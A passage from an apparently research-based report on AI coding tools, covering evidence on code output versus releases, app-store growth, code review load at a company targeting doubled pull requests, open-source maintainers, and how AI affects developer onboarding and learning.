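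The data also cover only public projects. In November 2025, just 24% of the people using Copilot's unsupervised agent appeared in the public data, and the rest used it only on private code. Public projects accounted for 73% of use among those who did appear, so the study describes their work fairly well. It is less informative about companies, where review rules and release schedules are often stricter.

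There is less evidence from inside companies. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* reports figures from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. In 2025, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and completed 21% more tasks, but reviews took 91% longer. Companies as a whole showed no measurable improvement in how often they deployed software, how long a change took to reach customers or how often a change caused a failure. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, also found in 2025 that AI use was associated with faster but less stable delivery, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026). Both findings are correlations, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways. Still, the findings make it unlikely that companies ship nearly all of the extra code without trouble.

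Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from how many people rated or downloaded an app. Heavy users of AI tools in Faros AI's data had 9% more bugs. If some of the additional releases fix bugs in earlier ones, the 30% increase overstates the rise in useful software.

Another problem is that the pass-through formula holds human effort at the later layers fixed. A developer who saves ten hours on coding probably spends some of them on review and release work, as Amdahl's law assumes. If that happened in this study, releases rose by only 10% with autocomplete even though people put more effort into the later steps. The true σ would then be below 0.25, which means the steps would be harder to substitute for one another than the estimate implies.

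### New apps and their users

Demirer and colleagues tracked four app stores until May 2026, which provides a check that doesn't depend on GitHub. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google's Play Store fell from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

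They then added up how much people used each month's new apps in the first three months, counting downloads on Android and Chrome and ratings on the iPhone, because Apple doesn't publish downloads. Total use was flat on both phone platforms and fell on Chrome, where it was already falling. A larger share of the new apps had almost no users. On the iPhone, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and on Chrome the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

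Newer figures from the research firm Sensor Tower fit this pattern. Mendes (2026) reports in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* that the number of new iPhone apps doubled in the first half of 2026, while downloads rose by 2%. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* puts the number of new apps at about 560,000 in those six months, against about 600,000 in all of 2025. AI is the likely cause, but the surge follows a long decline. Tilley (2026) reports in *The Vibe Coding Effect* that the number of new apps fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, which implies close to 900,000 in 2016, long before coding agents existed.

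The new apps might be worse than the old ones, or they might be just as good but compete for limited attention, since people have only so much time for their phones and find most apps through search rankings and recommendations. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. They argue that the extra apps have not given consumers a better choice, because if people had switched to better-suited apps, those apps would have passed such low thresholds. That is probably right for now, but most of the apps were only months old, and new products often need several rounds of improvement before they find their users.

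App stores also leave out software that people write for themselves or their own company. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) examines cases where customers use coding agents to build alternatives to commercial products. Neither study measures how many customers cancelled a subscription because they built a replacement, so the amount of this software is unknown. Flat app-store use is therefore good evidence about apps for the general public but weak evidence about business software.

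### If agents also review and release

Extra code adds little to output in the model because effort at the later layers is held fixed. In the earlier example with θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, 2.8 times as much code raised the next layer's output by 24%. If AI reviewers also double the effective effort at that layer, its output rises by 127%. If they raise that effort 2.8-fold, output also rises 2.8-fold, matching the increase in code. Once code is plentiful, faster review therefore raises output far more than faster coding, which could add only another two percentage points without more review effort. Releases could rise quickly after years of small gains if agents become good at the steps that now limit them.

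Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools take over later stages of the work, and there are early signs of this. Agents that work alone raised commits by 34% but pull requests by 72%, because they open pull requests themselves. This is the one clear case in the study where the gain is larger at a later stage. The coding-agent projects in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* already merge 13 to 34 commits a day with almost instant reviews, and one of them, OpenCode, published 136 releases in July 2025, more than four a day. But these teams make tools for other programmers, who can tolerate frequent small updates, and a bank would have more trouble releasing its payment system that often.

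Reviewing is also harder to automate than running tests. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes a physicist supervising a coding agent on scientific software who found an invalid calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. A reviewer without a physicist's knowledge, human or AI, would probably have approved it. Agents may also hand over work that is far from finished. In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026), which concerns large, established company codebases, an agent completed only one of 43 development requests under each of three successive versions of its instructions and tools. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, and current models would surely do better.

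If agents learned to check and ship their own work reliably, premise 2 would hold almost fully for the steps a software team controls. The team would still have to decide what to build, and customers would still have to want it.

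## Code review and coordination within a team

A team's output here means the changes its members write, review and merge in a given period. We can't calculate it by adding up what each member could produce alone, because a colleague has to spend time reading each pull request, asking about it and sometimes changing their own code to fit.

Suppose five developers each work 30 hours a week on code, and a change takes five hours to write and one to review. Each writes five changes and reviews five, so the team merges 25. One of them, Ana, then gets an agent that halves her writing time, and she writes ten changes. Her colleagues have more to review, which leaves them time for about 19 changes of their own instead of 20, and the team merges 29. If Ana's AI-written changes are longer and take three hours each to review, her colleagues finish only about 16, and the team merges 26. Ana's output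 doubles in both cases, but the team merges four more changes in the first case and one more in the second. A researcher who compared Ana with her colleagues would also overstate her gain, because her colleagues' output fell.

The weak-link model of Demirer and colleagues holds reviewers' effort fixed, but a real team can respond to a backlog of unreviewed code by shifting time from writing code to reviewing it, using software to do the reviews, or reviewing less carefully.

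### A company that set out to double its pull requests

The company that He and colleagues studied sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The researchers consider the company close to a best case for AI, so most firms should expect less.

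The company approached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers who were active in both periods increased their output to 2.15 times its earlier level, so new hires don't explain the result.

The raw rise also reflects other changes at the company, so the researchers used difference-in-differences to isolate the effect of AI. Output rose by only about 10% around the announcement. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as she accumulated more AI-written code. At April 2026 levels of use, these two effects add up to a 1.46-fold rise, the researchers' preferred estimate.

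The evidence for the 12% jump is stronger than for the later growth, because developers who ship more for any reason also accumulate more AI-written code. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5–26%, and light users gained nothing. He and colleagues treat these differences as descriptive, since high productivity may lead to heavy use as much as the reverse.

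Two stricter methods gave weaker results. Ordinary difference-in-differences partly compares later adopters with early adopters, whose output may still be rising because of AI. The stricter methods compare adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted. One gave an average gain of 14%, significant only at the 10% level, and the other gave 18%, which is not statistically significant. These are averages over all the months after adoption, so they are comparable to the 22% average from the researchers' own model, not to the 1.46-fold rise for the final month.

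The stricter methods may subtract part of AI's effect. Almost everyone had adopted AI by early 2026, so these methods relied on a small group of non-users, whose output was rising too. Some of this group were probably using AI, since 36 of the 113 developers with no recorded use had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled AI-authored. He and colleagues put AI's effect on the whole company between about 1.5-fold, if none of the rise shared by users and non-users came from AI, and 2.09-fold, if all of it did. Even the lower figure is generous, because most of it depends on the link with accumulated use. The evidence that AI raised output is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

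Engineers facing a public target do not appear to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet it. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. At April 2026 levels of use, new features per developer were up 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. But AI tends to write longer code, so bigger pull requests don't prove that each one accomplished more.

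### Who gained, and in which code

The researchers estimated the gain for each group using a simpler model, which gives 42% on average, so the differences between groups are more informative than the size of the gain for any one group.

| Group | Rise in pull requests with AI |
|---|---|
| Engineers below senior level | 27% |
| Senior engineers | 42% |
| Staff engineers (one level above senior) | 39% |
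| Principal engineers (16 people) | 38% |
| Managers | 86% |
| Work in projects created since 2022 | 44% |
| Work in older projects | 12%, not significant |

The differences among the four levels of engineer are not statistically significant. Managers probably gained most because many had been writing little code and AI let them return to it.

The gap between old and new code is significant and fits METR's finding that experienced developers were slower with AI on mature projects. The company's oldest code dates from 2012 and is in Ruby, while its newer services use TypeScript, Python and Go, so He and colleagues could not separate the effect of the code's age from that of its language. A bank or an airline with decades-old systems should be cautious about expecting this company's average gain.

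### What happened to review

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025 to April 2026, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mostly by having software do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
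| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The amount of human review rose even though its share fell, because the total number of pull requests tripled. People commented on 21% of them, down from 39%, but that was still about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. The number of reviewers grew at roughly the same rate, and the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. The median reviewer's silent approvals, those with no written comment, roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from one in nine to almost one in three, and their number rose about ninefold.

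Work that still went through careful human review did not get faster. AI-labelled pull requests took 20% longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. Among pull requests with written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from 63 hours before the rise in volume. The company's overall times improved in 2026 because it sent less work through careful human review.

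He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. In the week after merging an AI-labelled pull request, its author was more likely than usual to open a bug fix in the same project, but the likelihood of opening a new feature rose by nearly the same amount, which suggests that these authors were just busier.

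These measures would miss many faults. A revert happens only if someone notices the fault and chooses to undo the whole change, and the measure of follow-up fixes doesn't count those made by a colleague. Bug fixes also grew faster than any other type of pull request. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones.

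### Open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code and let anyone propose changes, but a small group of maintainers decides which to accept. An extra contribution often creates work that the maintainers did not ask for. In January 2026 cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because AI-generated reports were overwhelming its reviewers.

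*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) draws on GitHub's own records of which projects' developers used Copilot. It covers 7,637 projects in 2021 and 2022, when Copilot was still an autocomplete tool, and compares each project that adopted it with a weighted mix of non-users that had followed the same path beforehand. Copilot raised the number of merged pull requests by 5.9%, partly because 3.4% more developers contributed. But the average pull request took 8% longer to merge and attracted 6.5% more comments.

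The extra discussion offset only part of the gain. Projects merged 5.1% more pull requests within ten days and 3.5% more within one day. Bug reports rose in total but not per merged pull request. Maintainers also reviewed more than before, so neglect of review can't explain the delay.

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, found a heavier burden on maintainers. The first version of Copilot, a limited preview released in June 2021, officially supported only five programming languages, so they compared Microsoft-owned projects in those languages with others in languages such as C# and Java, over the year before and the year after the release. Their data cover 2,755 projects and 1,699 contributors.

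The projects in supported languages gained 18% more lines of code and 4% more pull requests. Contributors also added 2.4% more follow-up commits for the same number of pull requests, which suggests that the first versions were slightly worse. The most active quarter of contributors made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, while the least active quarter made 43.5% more commits.

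Xu and colleagues conclude that AI diverts experts from writing code to checking other people's. This is plausible, but by their own calculation, each core contributor reviewed only about 10 more pull requests a year while making 164 fewer commits. Ten reviews can't explain that large a fall unless each takes days. The rise in reviews is also significant only at the 10% level in their main comparison of core contributors with everyone else. Part of the fall in commits might be chance, because people who were unusually busy one year tend to be less busy the next. The comparison with other languages removes this effect only if it was equally strong in both groups.

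The two studies also reach different conclusions about who gains. Song and colleagues found that core developers' share of merged pull requests rose by 6.5%, and that contributions from occasional developers waited relatively longer. Their result deserves more weight here because they knew where developers used Copilot, while Xu and colleagues had to infer it from the programming language. The studies also use different measures, and a core developer might make fewer commits while getting more pull requests merged. Both found that AI-assisted contributions bring more review work for maintainers.

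Neither study covers agents. The best evidence on them from open-source projects is *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which shares some researchers with the company study. It matched 806 projects that had added a settings file for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected and made 55% more commits. After two months the gain had disappeared.

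Two signs of lower quality lasted longer. Warnings from static analysis tools, which scan code for likely faults without running it, rose by 30%. Code complexity, a score for how hard the code is for a person to follow, rose by 42%. Both rose partly because the projects had grown. After the researchers controlled for size, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, but code was still about 9% more complex.

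Messier code probably explains only part of the slowdown. The researchers found that complexity and warnings reduced later output, but they estimate that complexity would have had to triple to cancel the gain from Cursor, and it rose by less than half. They think that many developers also tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less. In the company study, which used a similar design, the gain persisted. Developers there had newer models, and management pushed them strongly to keep using them.

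Half of the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer, and such small groups often have nobody available to review each change. The study's findings on AI-written code therefore apply better to projects with little review than to companies that require it. The tools have also improved a great deal since mid-2025.

### A team of one

If coordination uses up part of the gain, a firm can try to remove it by shrinking the team. A team of four has six pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, while a developer working alone has none. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco. The bank had planned for four people to build a digital signature service over six three-week periods. One engineer, using AI agents for requirements, specifications and code, finished it in three of those periods and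 accepted 90% of the AI-written code without structural changes. Testers found one defect before release, and none has turned up since.

Each piece of work still took 15 to 20 days from start to finish, even as the engineer's output rose, because it had to wait for testing windows, accessibility checks and other teams. Using a smaller team removed the need for coordination within the team, but not with the rest of the bank.

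The case is a single project, reported by the people who ran it. The engineer had over eight years' experience, four of them with this bank's systems, and was the only reviewer of core code during development. Vilas Boas and colleagues argue that the engineer's knowledge replaced the checks that teammates would have made. A firm would need many engineers with similar experience to staff many such teams.

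### Delivery speed and stability across teams

DORA's annual survey examines whether faster coding goes along with faster and more reliable delivery in ordinary organisations. The 2024 survey linked AI use to slower delivery. The latest edition, from September 2025, draws on nearly 5,000 technology professionals and over 100 hours of qualitative data. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI use is now linked to faster delivery, but that delivery is still often less stable, meaning more releases fail or need urgent repair.

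According to TechTarget (2025), 90% of respondents used AI, up from 76% a year earlier, and 59% said it had improved the quality of their code. Both findings could be true if each change is slightly better but teams release many more changes, or larger ones, without improving their testing. Respondents may also have been too optimistic, as developers were in METR's first trial.

The main conclusion of *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) is that AI is an amplifier, making strong organisations stronger and the problems of weak ones worse. *DORA Report 2025* (Schiele, 2025) summarises the reason: without clear workflows and good coordination between teams, the gains from faster individual work are lost at later stages. This is plausible, but a survey can't show that AI widened the gap between strong and weak organisations, since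 well-run teams may just have been better at using it.

Records of teams' work show a similar pattern. CircleCI, which sells a service that builds and tests code automatically, analysed 28 million runs. *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (Powell and Schmitt, 2026) reports that average throughput rose by 59%, with almost all of the gain going to the top teams. For the median team, throughput on the main branch, where finished code goes, fell by 7%, according to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly. The share of builds that succeeded fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. Builds fail when checks catch a problem, so the fall shows that more faulty or incompatible code is arriving, but not necessarily that more of it is reaching customers.

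Companies with a lot of AI-written code have started to strengthen the checks that come after code review. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how the company changed its testing, monitoring and ability to undo a bad release after the number of merged changes more than doubled. These changes are meant to quickly catch the faults that reviewers miss.

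In a 2026 survey by Atlassian, which makes project management software, engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools improved over that year, so the share probably fell because developers gave more realistic answers or because new work took up the time saved.

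### Hidden debt or unnecessary review

The company in the doubling case let about a third of its pull requests through without human review, and nothing obvious broke. People disagree about whether much of the old review was unnecessary or the company is building up technical debt, meaning code that works today but will be slow or risky to change.

One reason to think much of the review was unnecessary is that it was already shallow. Reviewers approved about half of the company's pull requests without comment both before and after the target. Some of them had probably read the code and found nothing wrong, but nothing is lost when software replaces a reviewer who approves code without reading it. The flat revert rate fits this view, as does Song and colleagues' finding that bugs per pull request did not rise.

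Teams can also do less human review overall while doing more of the most useful kind. According to O'Reilly, the team that builds Claude Code uses AI to check style, look for bugs and generate tests, but sends security-sensitive code and legal risks to human specialists. If companies choose well what to send to people, the share of code that people review is a poor measure of safety.

The O'Reilly article, by contrast, argues that review should become slower and more sceptical. AI-written code is usually tidy and follows conventions, so its faults tend to be mistaken assumptions that a reviewer won't see by skimming. These faults also take time to appear. Xu and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that entered the encryption software OpenSSL in 2011 and exposed passwords and credit card numbers. It went unnoticed for years, and a study that looked for reverts or fixes within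 two weeks would have recorded the change that introduced it as sound. The Cursor study by He and colleagues shows that complexity can build up while a project still appears to be working. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, a benefit that counting reverts doesn't measure.

Nobody has established how many serious faults silent approvals used to catch, or whether AI reviewers now catch the same ones, and the disagreement depends largely on these two facts. The evidence so far makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely at this company, but it gives little indication of whether quality is slowly declining. The fall from 39% to 21% in the share of pull requests with written human comments is more worrying than the loss of silent approvals.

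A company could settle much of this with a trial. It would randomly choose low-risk pull requests to skip human review, keep the automated checks for all of them, and trace every later failure to the change that caused it. If one reviewed change in 200 causes an incident and skipping human review raises that rate by half, the trial would need about 16,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company in the doubling case handled about 7,000 pull requests a month on average, so it could have filled both groups in under five months if all its pull requests had been eligible.

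Incident counts would still not reveal code that works but is hard to change. To detect it, the company would have to track both groups for a year or more and compare how long developers take to modify the code. It could get a quicker, rougher answer by asking senior engineers to re-review a random sample of old pull requests, without telling them which ones a person had checked. If they found serious problems equally often in both sets, the original human review probably added little.

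## Onboarding new developers

The engineer at Itaú Unibanco who did a four-person project alone had worked on the bank's systems for four years. A newcomer doesn't yet know the team's code and practices, and learning them takes up her time and her colleagues'. If AI shortens this onboarding period, the team gets more software from the same number of people.

How long onboarding lasts depends on what a manager measures. Time to first contribution runs from a newcomer's start date until her first pull request is merged, though many company statistics use the tenth. Time to full output ends when she produces as much as an established colleague in a similar role. Time to understanding ends when she can explain how the system works, predict what a change will break and find the cause of an unfamiliar failure.

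A new developer's first contribution, full output and understanding of the code can come many months apart. With a coding agent, a newcomer to an invoicing program could correct a spelling mistake on the login page and merge the change on her first morning. By taking small, well-described tasks, she might merge as many pull requests as her colleagues within two months. A year later she might still not know why the program rounds tax differently in two places. AI could therefore bring forward the first contribution and full output, while understanding comes no sooner or even later.

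### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. When the project fell behind, he added programmers, and he later concluded that they had delayed it further. His 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* contains the rule now known as Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He called it an "outrageous oversimplification", but the reasons behind it are sound. Newcomers produce little until they have learned the project, established developers have to stop work to teach them, and larger teams have to spend more time keeping everyone informed.

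Suppose four established developers have three months of work left, or 12 person-months. Their manager adds two newcomers, whose output rises steadily from zero to that of an established developer over six months. Each newcomer takes up half of a colleague's time at first, and this falls steadily to zero over the same six months. After three months, the newcomers have done 1.5 person-months of work but taken up 2.25 person-months of their colleagues' time, so the project finishes about five days late. If the newcomers reached full output in three months, and mentoring ended then too, the project would finish about a week early.

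In this example, a newcomer with a six-month ramp takes four months to make up for the time her colleagues spend on her. Shortening the ramp to three months cuts that to two. AI could therefore make it worth adding people to some late projects where Brooks would have advised against it. But the example leaves out communication. Going from four people to six raises the number of pairs who may need to talk from 6 to 15, and learning the code faster does not reduce that number.

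### What a shorter ramp is worth

Most hires don't join a late project, so the gain over a whole year matters more. A newcomer whose output rises evenly from zero to full over six months delivers 3 person-months of work in that time. If she reaches full output in three months instead, she delivers 4.5 (1.5 in the first three months and 3 in the next three), a gain of 1.5 person-months. A ten-person team that hires one person a year has 120 person-months of capacity, so halving the time to full output adds 1.25%.

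The gain grows with the number of people who are new.

| Ten-person team, ramp cut from six months to three | Person-months saved in a year | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces one person | 1.5 | 1.25% |
| Replaces four people | 6 | 5% |
| Doubles to twenty at the start of the year | 15 | 6.25% |
| Exchanges all ten with other teams once | 7.5 | 6.25% |

The last row assumes that developers who move within a company start at half of full output, because they already know its tools and practices. For new hires, mentoring increases the saving by half if it follows the same pattern as in the late project, so the stable team gains about 1.9% instead of 1.25%.

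For a stable team, even a large improvement in onboarding is small compared with the 25–40% increase in pull requests that agents probably bring. Better onboarding matters much more to a fast-growing start-up or a consultancy that moves staff between clients. Companies that have cut junior hiring have less onboarding to improve.

### Learning curves in customer support

The most detailed learning curves with and without AI come from customer support, where a company can count results by the hour. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 people who answered customers' chats for a business software company. The company gave different workers an AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, at different times. The assistant suggested replies, which the workers could use, edit or ignore.

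Workers with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The increase was 30% among the less skilled and less experienced, and close to zero among the most skilled, whose conversations became slightly worse. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant. In NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, workers who got the assistant in their fifth month resolved about 3.2 issues an hour by their tenth month, compared with 2.6 for those who never had it.

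Besides reaching full output sooner, the workers seem to have gained some lasting skill from the assistant. When a software outage made it unavailable, those who had been using it still did better than they had before it arrived, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely.

A later experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), found a similar pattern of shorter chats and happier customers, with the largest gains among weaker workers. The important difference is that it found no improvement in how often workers solved the customer's problem.

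There are good reasons to doubt that these learning curves apply to programmers. A support worker handles many short chats, and a good suggestion in one often helps with the next, while a developer may spend a week on one change and discover its faults months later. Developers can merge suggested code without reading it, whereas support workers have usually read the suggested replies they send. The support assistant also helped little with topics that had too few past examples to learn from. The reasons behind a company's software design often pose the same problem, because a coding agent can read all of the code but not the decisions that nobody wrote down.

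### Time to the tenth pull request

The main figures on onboarding in software companies come from DX, a vendor of software for measuring developers' productivity. Engineering Enablement's *AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise* reports DX's data on how long new hires at six multinational companies took to merge their tenth pull request. DX did not assign AI tools at random.

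| Use of AI | Days to tenth pull request |
|---|---|
| Daily | 49 |
| Weekly | 73.5 |
| Monthly | 84 |
| None | 91 |

Engineering Enablement's *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI* (2026) covers a random sample of 400 companies and includes only developers who use AI daily. Their average ramp-up time was 33 days as of April 2026, down from 39 in the last quarter of 2025 and less than half its level in early 2024.

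The gap between daily AI users and non-users in the time they took to merge their first ten pull requests is about what we'd expect if daily users merged twice as many at every stage but learned the company's code no faster. After onboarding, daily users in the six companies merged 1.3 pull requests a week and non-users 0.65. At those rates, ten pull requests take about 54 days for daily users and 108 days for non-users, slightly longer than each group of newcomers needed for its first ten. The gap therefore doesn't show that AI halves the time it takes to learn a company's code.

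AI may have contributed little to the doubling. New hires who use AI every day may have jobs that involve more coding, or may have joined better-organised teams. The count is also a poor measure of ramp-up, because it shows no slow start for either group. Newcomers tend to get small starter tasks, which would explain why no slow start appears.

In a separate dataset of more than 20,000 developers, DX found that new hires who used AI daily merged up to 55% more pull requests than longer-serving colleagues who used it less often. DX's *Does tenure change how developers benefit from AI tools* adds that developers with deep product knowledge get the most out of AI, so the tools don't appear to make that knowledge redundant. DX acknowledges that its pull request counts don't measure quality, rework or how well new hires understand the systems they change. The counts also leave out reviewers' time.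 If a newcomer opens twice as many pull requests before she knows the code, senior colleagues may spend more time reviewing them than they would have spent teaching her.

### Newcomers in unfamiliar code

Researchers have run a few small experiments on people using AI to change unfamiliar code. The paper *ChatGPT* (Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues, 2026) reports one with ten advanced students, all with some experience as professional developers. They had to repair user registration in a web application with 35,000 lines of code in 227 files, which meant changing five files. Five participants could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in early 2025, and the other five could only search the web. The researchers also graded how well each participant understood the system afterwards.

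Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would still happen about one time in four, so the result on its own proves little. In each group, one person was graded as understanding the system well, three moderately and one poorly. Among those with a moderate understanding, two of the three with ChatGPT finished the task and none of the three without it did. ChatGPT may have let people succeed with less understanding than they would have needed without it.

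*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) summarises two more experiments of this kind. In one, with 15 participants, GitHub Copilot improved performance on tasks in an existing code base but did not improve comprehension of it. The other, with 21 participants, found no major difference in comprehension, but those who let the AI direct their work did well only while they had access to it. None of these experiments had enough participants to detect a modest effect in either direction.

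People who already know a codebase may also be better at using AI to understand it. *LACY* (2026), a paper on guided tours of a company's code for new developers, cites a study in which experienced contributors using AI tools gave expert-level insights 70% of the time, and less experienced ones 48%. *LACY* takes this as a sign that the tools help people who know the code more than people who need to learn it. That conclusion needs a comparison without AI, because experienced contributors would probably have given better answers anyway. A stronger argument for guided tours is that an assistant that only answers questions is of limited use to someone who doesn't yet know what to ask.

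### Learning a new library with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known evidence that AI can speed up work without speeding up learning. The randomised trial included 52 programmers who used the programming language Python at least once a week. More than half had been coding for seven years or more, but none had used Trio, a Python library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They were therefore in a similar position to capable new hires who have to learn an unfamiliar tool.

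Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, following short instructions. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution if they asked. All of them then took a 14-question, 27-point quiz without AI. It covered Trio's main concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 100 such trials. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15. The gap was widest on debugging, probably because participants without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, against one with AI) and had to work out the causes themselves.

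The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. It probably understates the time saved, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished it. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, participants with AI were significantly faster, and the gap in quiz scores was even larger. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

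### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six styles.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
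| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. Asking the AI about concepts took only two or three minutes longer than having it do the work. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it took longer and did not improve scores, so the benefit seems to come from thinking about the code.

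But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked more questions may have been more curious or able programmers who would have scored well anyway. The trial is good evidence that access to AI lowered scores on average, but only weak evidence that a company could prevent the loss by teaching newcomers to ask better questions.

In a critical reply, the newsletter Engineer's Codex objected that only two people used the highest-scoring style, that the quiz left out code writing, which is what AI helps with most, and that absorbing a 35-minute tutorial is not the same as forming a skill. The first criticism is correct, and the samples for the other five styles are small too. The second matters less for onboarding, because a developer who reviews AI-written code mainly needs to read and debug it. The third is the most serious, because skills form over months or years, as Shen and Tamkin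 acknowledge, and nobody knows whether the gap would close as participants kept using Trio.

### Follow-up experiments on understanding

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require less of the user. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *(Im)Paired Programming* by having 54 computer science students build a web page with a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets.

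Students who used the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features using only the limited chatbot, the agent group did little better than the others, despite starting from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

Novices who used the agent submitted code as accurate as the stronger students' code, but they understood it less. A manager who judges new hires by their early output could therefore miss which of them are learning. Students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time scored 78% on the questions, against 62% for those who accepted changes automatically. However, the students who approved each file already knew more about web programming, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

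Oertel and colleagues found a smaller loss. They had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of code by hand and another with a chat assistant. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces and in a third the participants had never seen. On average, participants found 89% of the errors in their own code, 80% in the code they had produced with AI and 67% in the unseen code.

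For a newcomer, the comparison with unseen code may matter most, because colleagues wrote most of the code she works on. She will probably understand a feature she built with AI better than one a colleague built before she arrived, though less well than one she wrote herself. With the assistant, participants spent about ten minutes less on programming and only half a minute more on finding errors. But each task involved a single short function. In a large system, poor understanding of the code might cause a developer problems every time she changes it.

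### If the AI is always available

All three experiments tested people after taking away the AI they had worked with, but a developer at work usually still has it. If she can ask an agent why the invoicing program rounds tax in two ways, perhaps she doesn't need to remember the answer. How much the results matter for companies depends largely on how much weak understanding hinders someone who can still use the tool, which none of the experiments measured.

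The sessions that Anderson and colleagues recorded suggest that misunderstandings can seriously set back developers who use AI. One participant misunderstood how the web page connected to the rest of the application and repeated the mistake in prompts, so ChatGPT's advice was based on it. The participant never finished. Another accepted a wrong assumption from ChatGPT and spent an hour trying to find the resulting error. These are only two people, and they used a model from early 2025 and had to paste code into a chat window. Current agents read the project themselves and would probably avoid both mistakes. They would have more trouble with a newcomer who misunderstands what a change is for.

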